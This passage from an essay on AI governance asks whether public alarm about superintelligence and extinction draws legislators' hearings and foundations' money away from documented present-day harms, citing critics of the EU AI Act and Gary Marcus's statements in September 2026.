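Legislators can't do this so easily. A committee that gives six of its ten hearings to superintelligence has four left for benefits systems and facial recognition. Foundations have to make similar choices with their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how legislators and foundations divide their time and money. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes a similar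 charge about the EU's AI Act, arguing that talk of extinction helped companies to weaken the rules.

Fear of a catastrophe could also help people with ordinary complaints, because it may lead politicians to pass laws on outside testing, incident reports and liability. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and laws before and after a surge of alarm, and separate the effects of the alarm from those of new products such as ChatGPT.

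Marcus's statements in September 2026 are consistent with both explanations. On 9 September he quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. He disagreed with the estimate but used it to argue for a boycott of generative AI over the harm the technology could do now. The next day he wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made the situation worse.
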